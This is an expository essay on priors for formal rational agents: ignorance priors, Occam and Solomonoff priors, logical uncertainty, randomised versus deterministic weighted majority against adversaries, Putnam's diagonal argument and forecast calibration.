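# Logical priors and adversarial environments in formal models of rational agents

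## Priors, ignorance and uncertainty about mathematics

In decision theory and learning theory, a formal model of a rational agent has three parts: a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it sees any evidence; a rule for revising those probabilities as evidence comes in, usually Bayes' theorem; and a rule for choosing actions, usually to take whichever action has the highest expected payoff. Textbooks state both rules in a line, but the prior is much harder to supply, for two reasons. First, the agent may have to be uncertain about mathematical statements, and no program can assign probabilities to all of them in a way that respects all of logic. Second, the agent may face an environment that can predict it, such as an opponent who has read its source code and can exploit any regularity in its guesses.

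A prior covers whole sequences of observations, so it also determines how an agent will respond to evidence. Two agents can give the same probability to each observation taken by itself and still update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, illustrates this with an urn of ten balls, each red or white, from which an agent draws without putting any back. One agent knows that the urn holds five balls of each colour. Another knows only that someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and then made each ball red with that probability. Before drawing, both agents give a 50% chance of red on any given draw. After drawing three red balls, the first agent puts the chance of a fourth red at 2/7, since two of the seven remaining balls are red. The second puts it at 4/5, because three reds suggest that the random number was high.

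### Why ignorance is not a fair coin

An ignorance prior is a prior meant to express that the agent knows nothing relevant. For a string of bits, the obvious candidate treats each bit as an independent toss of a fair coin, so that all strings of a given length are equally probable. This follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. The prior also seems to meet the physicist E. T. Jaynes's requirement for objective priors, quoted in the paper *Testing for Priors*, that the same prior information should always lead to the same prior probabilities.

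But an agent that knows a coin is fair already knows a lot about it. Under independent fair coin flips, 1,000 zeros in a row have probability 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, so an agent with this prior is almost certain, before seeing any bits, that the source does not emit only zeros. Even after 999 zeros, the agent gives a one a 50% chance of coming next. An agent that was really ignorant about the source would not offer odds of 10^301 to one against its being stuck at zero.

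Rudolf Carnap had worked through the same failure decades earlier in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). He imagines a world of 101 things, each of which either has or lacks a single property. There are 2^101 complete descriptions of this world, and the indifferent prior gives them equal weight. Suppose the first hundred things all turn out to have the property. Exactly two descriptions fit that evidence, and they differ only in whether the last thing has the property, so the probability that it does is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if fifty of the hundred had the property, or none. Carnap concluded that adopting this prior means resolving never to let past experience influence expectations.

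Carnap proposed instead to spread the probability equally over how many things have the property (any number from 0 to 101), and then to divide each number's share equally among the descriptions with that number. After a hundred positive cases, the probability that the next is also positive is then 101/102. Both priors treat possibilities equally, but they give 1/2 and 101/102 on the same evidence because the principle of indifference does not determine which possibilities to count. Carnap thought the principle was too general to keep, and held that the prior he preferred could be justified only by its consequences.

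For a single property his answer agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Applied to bits, the rule amounts to assuming a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. This prior handles long runs much better than the fair coin does, giving 1,000 zeros in a row a probability of 1/1,001. But an agent that starts from it can learn only a frequency. It gives a strict alternation of zeros and ones, 1,000 bits long, a probability of about 4 × 10^-303, some 25 times less than a fair coin would.

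A uniform prior handles general laws badly. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a uniform density over the fraction of black balls in an urn gives probability zero to any exact fraction, including 1. Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero, so the hypothesis that all the balls are black stays at zero however many black balls are drawn. After 1,000 black balls, the agent gives probability 1,001/1,002 to the next ball being black, but only about 1/1,000 to the next million all being black.

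### Weighting hypotheses by their length

An agent that is to learn whatever pattern it meets needs a prior that leaves some probability for every pattern, and the patterns outnumber anything a person could list. The usual way round this is to let programs stand for patterns. An Occam prior, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and his preference for simple explanations, gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

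K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of a thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but the shortest program for the random number has to contain the number itself.

The standard prior gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that "every bit is zero" takes 100 bits to state, and that its only serious rival, the fair coin, has nearly all the remaining probability. The hypothesis starts at 2^-100, and each zero that arrives doubles its odds against the coin. The two are about equally probable after 100 zeros, and after 120 the odds favor the pattern by about a million to one. An agent with this prior therefore needs roughly one bit of evidence for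 each bit of description, whatever the pattern is.

Giving simple strings more probability leaves less for the others, because probabilities must sum to one. Simple strings are also rare. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. An Occam prior is therefore a strong assumption about the world. Yudkowsky accepts that the same is true of any prior that allows learning, since it must concentrate probability on some sequences. If the actual sequence is one of the others, an agent with that prior learns slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

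K is also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the language. Changing the language alters K by at most the length of an interpreter between the two languages, which is the same for every string. This difference is negligible for long strings but can matter for short ones, since a 200-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 2^200. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They answer that such a machine would be absurdly contrived and assume a "natural" one, though they admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The assumption is reasonable enough for ordinary science, where nobody picks the data to suit the machine.

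In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined these ideas into a single prior over sequences, a mixture of all programs weighted by length. It gives some probability to every computable sequence. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) argues that the prior can also confirm universal hypotheses, which the uniform density could not. By then Hutter had already built an agent, AIXI, around Solomonoff's prior. As *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length. It discards the programs whose output contradicts what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs, assuming that its later choices will be equally good.

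### Uncertainty about facts already settled

AIXI does not know which program it is facing, but it knows what any given program would do. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a man playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what a sequence of button presses will produce. No actual reasoner is in that position, since a person can read every line of a program and still not know what it prints.

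*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows which algorithm a computer is running but is unsure of the output. The uncertainty is empirical if the input came from a coin toss that the agent did not see, because someone has to look at the coin to resolve it. The uncertainty is logical if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and the agent has not done the calculation. In that case, the agent can resolve it by thinking, without observing anything further.

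A logical prior assigns probabilities to statements, such as those of mathematics, whose truth is already fixed but not yet known to the agent. The laws of probability forbid assigning 10% to "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", although that looks like the sensible value. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the statement follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a long but finite calculation, so every statement of arithmetic implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The agent must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the denial, and the agent must give the statement probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

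Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One axiom, for instance, is that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. An agent is coherent, relative to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, if its probabilities obey the laws of probability and every implication of the theory. It cannot, for example, consider a number more likely to be divisible by four than to be even. A coherent agent is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it accepts. If it accepts the axioms, it must already be certain of every theorem, including those not yet proved. Propositional coherence is a weaker condition that requires the laws of probability and the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but not necessarily implications that need longer proofs. An agent that gives 10% probability to a digit it hasn't calculated being a 7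 must give 90% to its not being a 7, but it may keep those probabilities until it does the calculation.

One familiar reason for requiring coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. An agent that prices a one-dollar ticket on the digit at ten cents is certain to lose to a bookmaker who has calculated the digit, since he knows whether to buy the ticket or sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, take this as a sign that requiring an agent to avoid every Dutch book is too strict, because the bookmaker can exploit any logical fact that he knows and the agent does not. Several authors have proposed that an implication should constrain the agent's probabilities only once the agent has a proof of it. A logical prior still has to supply the probability before the proof arrives.

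### What a program can hold

One could still define an ideal agent to be coherent, as AIXI is. The difficulty is writing it as a program. A quantity is computable if a program that always halts can calculate it to any desired accuracy. Pi is computable in this sense, but Solomonoff's prior and AIXI are not, even though every environment AIXI considers is computable.

Proofs that something is uncomputable commonly use a diagonal argument, which uses a given method to construct an object on which that method fails. For example, given any list of infinite bit strings, flipping the first bit of the first string, the second bit of the second, and so on produces a string that is not on the list. A similar argument applies to Alan Turing's halting problem. If a program could tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether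 the second will stop, and then does the opposite. Statements about whether programs halt can be expressed in arithmetic, and an argument of this kind shows that no computable prior is coherent with Peano arithmetic.

The construction requires a copy of the method it defeats, but no malice. An environment with access to the agent's method can use the same construction, and Yudkowsky calls one that then picks whatever is worst for the agent an "adversarial telepath". Anyone who wants an agent that could run therefore faces two questions. The first is whether a usable prior over mathematics can be written down, given that it must fall short of full coherence. The second is whether a preference for simplicity, which is itself a regularity in how the agent guesses, can still work in an environment that exploits such regularities.

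## Learning from experts against an adversary that knows the algorithm

The weighted majority algorithm combines the advice of several forecasters and does not require prior knowledge of which ones are good. Its randomised version has a better guarantee than its deterministic version. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, argues that this advantage exists only against an "adversarial telepath", and that the deterministic version should do better in almost all other settings.

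The algorithm itself is older. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, assume nothing about where the data come from, so their guarantees hold even for the worst possible sequence. Blum (1996), in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, explains the set-up with a weather forecast. Each day n experts say whether it will rain. The algorithm receives only their yes-or-no answers, makes its own prediction, and then learns whether it rained. The experts may be bad and may copy one another, so no method can guarantee any particular accuracy. The aim is to make not many more mistakes than the expert who turns out to have made the fewest.

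### The two versions and their guarantees

Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day, the deterministic version adds up the weights of the experts on each side and follows the side with the larger total. It halves the weight of every expert who was wrong at the end of each day.

Let m be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, M the number the algorithm makes, and W the total weight of all the experts, which starts at n. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes

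W ≤ n × (3/4)^M

The best expert has lost half its weight m times, and what remains is part of the total, so

W ≥ (1/2)^m

Combining the two inequalities and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log2 n) / log2(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log2 n)

If the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × (10 + 4), or about 33.7. So the algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The randomised version keeps the same weights but treats them as probabilities. If three quarters of the weight is behind rain, it predicts rain with probability 75%. Let F_i be the share of the weight that is on the wrong side on day i. The chance of a mistake that day is F_i, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of all the F_i. Halving the wrong experts' weights multiplies the total by 1 − F_i/2. As before, the final total is at least the weight of the best expert:

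(1/2)^m ≤ n × (1 − F_1/2) × (1 − F_2/2) × …

Since ln(1 − x) is never more than −x, taking natural logarithms gives

expected M ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n

For the same 16 experts, this comes to about 19.4 mistakes. The figure is an average over the algorithm's random choices for the worst sequence of weather, so a single run can exceed it. By Littlestone and Warmuth's formula, the chance of more than 33 mistakes in this example is at most about 3% if the weather does not react to the algorithm's guesses.

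With a gentler penalty than halving, the coefficient of m falls towards 2 in the deterministic bound and towards 1 in the randomised bound, but the term that depends on the number of experts grows.

### What the adversary can see

The improvement is puzzling, because the randomised version sometimes predicts the outcome that is less likely according to the weights. Yudkowsky compares this to guessing the colours of cards when 70% are blue and 30% are red. Always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while guessing blue on a random 70% of the draws and red on the rest is right only 58% of the time. The less likely predictions don't gather information either, since the algorithm gets the same feedback and updates the weights in the same way whatever it predicts.

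Blum explains that the first proof implicitly assumes an opponent. The total weight falls by only a quarter per mistake if barely more than half of it was on experts who were wrong each time. The bound also allows for the experts being wrong only on days when the algorithm is also wrong. Weather that behaved like this would have to follow the current weights exactly. The second proof allows an opponent who knows the experts, the weights and the probabilities, but not the random bits. Randomising "dilutes the worst case", in Blum's phrase, because on a day when the experts split almost evenly, this opponent can be certain of making the deterministic version wrong but can make the randomised version wrong only about half the time.

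Two upper bounds do not by themselves show which algorithm is better, as Yudkowsky also points out, because somebody might prove a tighter bound for the deterministic one. Littlestone and Warmuth show a limit to how much tighter that bound could be, using an attack that works on every deterministic algorithm. Suppose an adversary can find questions that divide the 16 experts in any way it likes. It asks one that splits them eight against eight, works out what the algorithm will answer, and declares the opposite answer correct. It repeats this with the eight experts who were right, then with the four who remain. The algorithm has now made three mistakes, and two experts have made none. The adversary picks a question on which these two disagree and asks it 21 times, declaring the algorithm wrong every time. One of the two experts must have been right at least 11 times, so that expert has made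 at most 10 mistakes, while the algorithm has made 24.

No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 24 mistakes against this adversary in this situation, while the randomised version makes at most 19.4 in expectation.

Yudkowsky then supposes that a quantum device generates the random bits and that the algorithm and the adversary each get a copy. The predictions are as random as before, but the better bound no longer holds. To an adversary that has the bits, the randomised algorithm is deterministic, so the attack above forces it to make 24 mistakes too. He concludes that the improvement came from restricting what the adversary may read, not from more intelligent prediction.

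Littlestone and Warmuth had openly stated that rule, which lets the data depend in any way on the algorithm's earlier predictions but not on its current random draw. If the data do not depend on the predictions at all, the bound on expected mistakes holds even when the algorithm draws one random number and reuses it every day. They also prove the same bound without randomness for a version that may answer with a fraction, such as 0.75 for rain, and whose penalty is the distance between its answer and the truth. Randomising thus lets an algorithm hedge when it has to answer yes or no.

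Yudkowsky accepts that unpredictability is sometimes the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer opponent who knows how the player chooses. Any method that the opponent can predict will do worse than average. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the games and loses a third. The same sequence of moves can be good if it came from a quantum noise source and bad if it came from a program that the opponent can run. But random play never does better than average, even against an opponent with habits that a thoughtful player could exploit.

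### When nobody is reading the agent's mind

Yudkowsky is suspicious of any claim that randomness improves an algorithm. He quotes Jaynes, who held that wherever there is a randomised way of doing something, there is a non-random way that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". An averaging argument supports most of this. A randomised algorithm becomes deterministic once its random bits are filled in, so for a fixed prior over inputs, its expected performance is an average over the expected performances of many deterministic algorithms. At least one of these must do as well as the average or better, and the agent could use that one instead.

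This is slightly weaker than Jaynes's principle, because the deterministic algorithm may only tie with the randomized one. It also doesn't show how to find the deterministic algorithm, which is presumably the part that takes extra thought. Finally, it holds only if the inputs stay the same when the agent changes its algorithm, and an adversary who has read the agent's code will change them.

The deterministic version of weighted majority follows the side with more weight. It has the same weights each day as the randomised version, so the two can be compared day by day. Suppose that a quarter of the weight is in the minority. The randomised version sides with the minority one time in four, so on average it makes a quarter of a mistake more than the deterministic version if the minority is wrong, and a quarter of a mistake less if the minority is right. Over a whole sequence, the deterministic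 version makes fewer mistakes on average if the minority's share of the weight has a larger total over the days when the minority is wrong than over the days when it is right. The adversary behind the first bound has experts dissent from the majority only on days when the dissenters are right, so the deterministic version makes more mistakes against it.

Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real-world problems, provided that some of the experts are right more than half the time. Richard, a reader of the post, ran a few simulations in which the experts' errors were independent, and the randomised version did worse on average. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow. The simulations support the prediction only weakly, because Richard gave no figures and used simulated experts rather than real problems. They also left out the harder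 case in which most of the experts share a mistake, since the majority is usually right when competent experts err independently.

### Aaronson's bit string

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with the averaging argument but gave a problem in which randomness provably helps. An algorithm can examine a string of n bits, one bit at a time. Exactly a quarter of the bits are ones, and the algorithm has to find out whether they are all in the left half or all in the right half.

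A deterministic algorithm needs n/4 + 1 looks in the worst case. If it finds only zeros in its first n/4 looks, each half still has at least n/4 unexamined places, so the ones could be in either. A randomised algorithm can look in random places until it finds a one. Each look has a 1/4 chance of success, so it needs about four looks on average, however long the string is. Aaronson first put the average at two, and a reader corrected him. For a string of a million bits, the deterministic algorithm needs 250,001 looks in the worst case, while the randomised one needs about four on average.

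Aaronson's average for the randomised algorithm is taken only over the algorithm's own random choices, so it holds for every string, including one that an enemy chose after studying the algorithm. Some readers objected that he was comparing a worst case with an average, since a deterministic algorithm also finishes quickly on most strings and an unlucky randomised one can take as long as any other. But the deterministic average holds only if the strings come from a suitable distribution. The risk of bad luck is also very small, since the chance that a hundred random looks all miss is about one in three trillion.

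Aaronson said that computer scientists analyse the worst case because they have no prior over inputs that they would trust, not because they believe the environment is actually hostile. Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he asked people to stop saying "in the worst case" and to state the full assumption that a superintelligent opponent can read all of the algorithm's state except the bits marked random. He thought an agent should work from its actual probability distribution over environments, because an environment with enough structure to cause trouble probably has enough structure to exploit. Aaronson answered that knowing the distribution is an enormous requirement, since someone writing a program usually has only a vague idea of what a typical input will be and still wants the program to work.

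### Steinhardt's case for randomness

Steinhardt (2014) sides with Aaronson in *The Power of Noise*, though he fully accepts the averaging argument. He agrees that an agent with a prior and a utility function always has a deterministic strategy at least as good as any random one. He concludes that in some situations people should not insist on reasoning from a prior.

Several of his examples don't require a superintelligence. Anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a somewhat better player can stop by choosing at random. In a trial of a job training programme, assigning people at random protects the result against factors nobody has thought of, whereas any other rule might be correlated with something that also affects their earnings. Researchers often run trials precisely because they know too little to model every such factor.

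He makes a similar point about software. A programmer can check whether a single input is a valid list of numbers, but cannot tell from one input whether it came from the right distribution. If one component works only for a certain distribution of inputs, every component that calls it will probably need a similar condition. A guarantee that holds for all inputs avoids this and lets programmers reuse the component in places its author never considered.

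His trading example differs in that neither party is trying to predict the other. A seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of receiving the object, each gains $50 on average. The lottery helps because the object cannot be divided.

Steinhardt's theoretical grounds are that randomness can be hard to do without. Nobody has proved that every fast randomised algorithm has a fast deterministic counterpart, although most computer scientists expect it. Mathematicians have shown that certain useful networks exist by proving that a random network has the required properties, sometimes long before anyone could construct one. These points are compatible with the averaging argument, which does not include the time needed to find the better deterministic method. But they count against Yudkowsky's recommendation to treat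 randomness as a sign of a mistake.

### Whether a prior over inputs is available

A theorem published by Andrew Yao in 1977, now called Yao's minimax principle, shows how the two positions fit together. It relates two quantities. The first is the lowest expected cost that a randomised algorithm can guarantee on every input. The second is the expected cost of the best deterministic algorithm when the inputs come from a known distribution, and that distribution is the hardest one possible. For a finite set of inputs and algorithms, the two are equal:

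min over randomised R, max over inputs x, of E[cost(R, x)] = max over distributions D, min over deterministic A, of E[cost(A, x)], with x drawn from D

The averaging argument proves that the left side cannot be smaller than the right. The reverse inequality follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

For Aaronson's problem, one reader suggested a deterministic search that alternates between the two halves of the string. Suppose that a coin toss decides which half contains the ones, and that their places within that half are random. Every second look is then in the correct half, where it has a 1/2 chance of finding a one. For long strings, the search takes about three looks on average if it starts in the correct half and four if it starts in the other, or 3.5 overall. No deterministic search does better against this distribution. A randomised search can also alternate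 between the halves, tossing a coin for where to start and choosing a random place each time. It averages about 3.5 looks on every string, so it relies on coin tosses that nobody else can see rather than on a belief about how the strings arise, as the deterministic search does.

An agent that randomises optimally therefore does about as well as if it knew that the inputs came from the hardest distribution. If they come from an easier one, it gives up what it could have gained by knowing that. For example, if the ones are nearly always scattered at random through the left half, an agent that relies on this can search there and usually finish in about two looks. If it is wrong and an adversary has put all the ones in the right half, the same search takes n/4 + 1 looks.

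Yudkowsky's advice works for an agent with a trustworthy prior over inputs. A prior that treats the input as a series of fair coin tosses is often untrustworthy. For example, simple forms of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, are slowest on lists that are already in order. Such lists are extremely improbable under the coin-toss prior, but ordinary programs often produce them.

An Occam prior gives more probability to orderly lists, but it has a related problem, which Steinhardt credits to Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai. Suppose one short program always solves a problem correctly and another sometimes gets it wrong. A third program can run both on successive inputs and print the first one on which they disagree. This program is only slightly longer than the other two combined, so the input it prints has a short description even if the input itself is very long. If the first two programs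 are L and M bits long, an Occam prior gives this input a weight of roughly 2^-(L + M), which for a long input is far more than the coin-toss prior gives it. An agent with an Occam prior must therefore expect inputs that defeat simple algorithms to be more common than most inputs of the same length, even if no adversary is choosing them.

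## Predicting a sequence that does the opposite of the forecast

For an agent that predicts a sequence one bit at a time, the worst possible input is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the agent predicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described such a sequence in 1963 and used it to attack Carnap's inductive logic, which he read as a plan for the best possible learning machine.

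Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions that Putnam set for a universal learning machine. It must eventually detect any computable pattern, so that after enough confirming cases the probability it assigns to the next one rises above 1/2 and stays there. It must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it as a method.

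No computable predictor can detect the pattern in every computable sequence. Let q be any computable predictor, a program that takes the bits so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. To generate the diagonal sequence for q, a second program runs q on the bits so far, writes a 0 if the answer is 1/2 or more and a 1 if it is less, and repeats. Each step finishes, so the sequence is computable. But q never gives more than a 50% chance to the bit that comes next, so it never detects the pattern.

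Such a sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule of succession starts with a forecast of 1/2, so the first bit of its diagonal sequence is 0. The forecast then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The sequence continues alternating 010101 forever. Laplace's rule cannot learn this pattern, although a person would notice it within a dozen bits.

Putnam's example of a computable pattern was the law that the things in prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law from data, so a theory of those methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law, and that he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. This restriction removes the conflict, because a computable method can learn every law that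 meets it, and the diagonal sequence for that method follows none of these laws.

### Solomonoff's prior and its mistake bound

Solomonoff's prior, which appeared a year after Putnam's argument, does learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970. Imagine a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and may print output as it reads. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

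M(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p for x

A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x, possibly followed by more bits, and no shorter beginning of the program does so. A given 20-bit minimal program has probability 2^-20, so it adds that much to the sum M(x). After seeing x, the agent's forecast that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. The forecasts for 0 and 1 can add to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and nothing more.

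The important property of M is dominance. Take any computable hypothesis about the sequence, including one that involves chance, and let μ(x) be the probability it gives to x. If the hypothesis takes K bits to write as a program for this machine, then for every string x, however long,

M(x) ≥ 2^-K × μ(x)

This holds because the coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^-K. If the hypothesis is a program that prints a single sequence, μ gives probability 1 to every opening stretch of that sequence, so M gives each stretch probability at least 2^-K.

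A limit on mistakes follows in two steps. The probability of the first n bits is the product of the forecasts for each bit in turn, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

−log2 M(x_1) − log2 M(x_2 | x_1) − … = −log2 M(x_1 … x_n) ≤ K

Each term is the loss on one bit of the sequence, and no term is negative. A forecast counts as a mistake if it made the bit that arrived no more probable than the other one. That bit then had a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on it was at least one bit. The losses add up to at most K, so there can be at most K mistakes. A sequence with a 50-bit program causes at most 50 mistakes, even if the sequence is a billion bits long.

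The derivation is similar to the one for weighted majority. Every program is an expert, and its starting weight depends on its length. Since one program is never wrong, a program that prints a wrong bit can lose all its weight instead of half.

The agent cannot tell from the bound when the mistakes will come. The sequence "a million zeros, then ones forever" has a short program, but an agent that has seen a million zeros will be almost certain of another. An agent therefore never knows that it has made its last mistake.

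For hypotheses that involve chance, the same calculation shows that, on any sequence, M loses at most K bits more than a computable predictor that takes K bits to write down. On fair coin tosses, for example, no predictor can have an expected loss below one bit per toss, and M loses at most a fixed amount more than that. Sterkenburg points out that this guarantee does not require the world to be computable. It compares M with computable predictors, which are the only kind people can build.

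### Why no program can compute it

The diagonal sequence for a predictor q has a short description if q does, since the program that generates it consists only of q and a loop around q. Suppose q takes 10,000 bits to write down and the loop takes 200. After a million bits, q has failed a million times to favour the bit that came next, while Solomonoff's prior has made at most 10,200 mistakes.

If a program could compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's prior, it could serve as q. It would then be wrong at every step, because the sequence always does the opposite of what q forecasts. But it could make at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the sequence's description. These two results contradict each other, so no such program exists.

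One can still approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The running total rises whenever another program prints x, and it never falls. Levin noticed that the functions with this weaker property include one that dominates all the others, and M is such a function. This seemed to avoid Putnam's argument, since M belongs to the same class as the methods it matches.

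However, the forecasts cannot be approximated from below. A forecast is the ratio of two running totals, and it can rise or fall as both grow. Sterkenburg proves the impossibility with another diagonal argument. If such an approximation existed, a program could write 1s while searching for a point at which the forecast of another 1 exceeds 1/2. It would eventually find one, because the prior learns any sequence that ends in 1s forever. The program would write a 0 at that point and start searching again. The resulting sequence is computable, but the prior would be wrong about it infinitely often, which the mistake bound rules out.

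An agent that has to announce a forecast must stop approximating at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so some sequence does the opposite of what it forecasts. If no computable rule decides this, the agent is not following an algorithm.

### Powerful predictors are complicated

A more modest aim is a computable predictor that learns all sequences up to some level of complexity, where learning a sequence means making only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg (2006) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that such a predictor must be about as complex as the sequences it can learn.

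Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits. It does not learn the sequence that always does the opposite of its forecast, so describing that sequence must take more than n bits. But the sequence can be described with only a constant number of bits more than the predictor, so the predictor's description must be at least n bits long, less that constant. Randomising the predictor does not help, because a program can simulate it, estimate how likely it is to predict 0 or 1 next, and output the less likely bit.

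Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It has built into it the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, which takes about n + 1 bits to write down. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed far enough, then uses the next bit from one that agrees with the data so far. No general method can compute this number for every n, so the proof that these predictors exist doesn't show how to build them. Legg's paper also argues that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors.

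The result concerns learning all sequences up to a given level of complexity. A trivial predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the billionth bit.

### How much of Putnam's argument stands

Putnam thought his argument counted only against probability functions like Carnap's. He thought scientists satisfy both conditions by keeping a list of proposed hypotheses and predicting with the first one that fits all the data so far. This method finds any true computable law that somebody eventually proposes.

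Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this only moves the difficulty into the list. A diagonal argument produces a computable law missing from any list that a program generates, so no program can generate a complete list. A Bayesian agent that takes its hypotheses from the same list does as well as Putnam's scientists. The argument therefore counts equally against every method of prediction, and Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal learning machine.

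Sterkenburg is also unconvinced that Solomonoff's prior can serve as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The prior's distinctive merit is that it learns every computable sequence, and any computable approximation loses this ability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, similarly argues that no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the prior's success, since any prior that dominates the computable hypotheses learns them all. The mistake bound suggests that simplicity has the smaller role of determining how many mistakes the agent may make before it learns each hypothesis.

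These criticisms concern prediction across all computable sequences. If each program is allowed only a fixed number of steps per bit, the prior becomes computable, and the same derivation gives the mistake bound for every sequence whose program is fast enough. This predictor's own diagonal sequence is not a counterexample, because generating each bit of it requires running the whole predictor, which takes longer than the time allowed. The drawback is the amount of computation, since covering all 50-bit programs means running more than a thousand trillion of them.

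*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives a much faster method that works under an unproven assumption. An unknown program of s bits, which may use random bits, generates the sequence within a time limit t. The algorithm treats part of the past sequence as background information and predicts how the rest will continue, giving more weight to short programs that run within a time limit. If the number of rounds is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), the forecast in a randomly chosen round is within ε of the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 100-bit program, with ε and δ both 0.1, this is 100,000 rounds times the constant. For a fixed δ, the running time grows only as a power of t/ε.

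The assumption is that a fast program can approximate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. This would be true if problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, were easy to solve on average, but most cryptographers expect that they are not. Hirahara and Nanashima note that efficient prediction on average is possible exactly when there are no one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

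If one-way functions exist, an environment can defeat fast predictors without using any information about them. A cryptographic generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a very long string, and no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. If the generator itself takes 1,000 bits to describe, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior makes at most about 1,256 mistakes on the whole string, because the prior ignores how long programs run.

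### Forecasts that nobody can catch out

A forecaster who announces probabilities can aim to be calibrated rather than to favour the right bit. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is about 70%, and likewise for every other value. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days will be wet.

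No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence. The statistician David Oakes argued this in 1985, and Philip Dawid, commenting on his paper, gave a simple way to construct a sequence on which a given forecaster is miscalibrated. The event happens only when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The sequence is computable if the forecaster is.

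Against Laplace's rule, the sequence again alternates strictly. The forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the event occurs only after forecasts below 1/2. After a thousand rounds, the low forecasts are above 0.499. Someone who rounds forecasts to the nearest percentage point sees a long series of 50% forecasts and an event that happens half the time. To notice the failure, an observer has to distinguish forecasts of exactly 1/2 from forecasts slightly below it.

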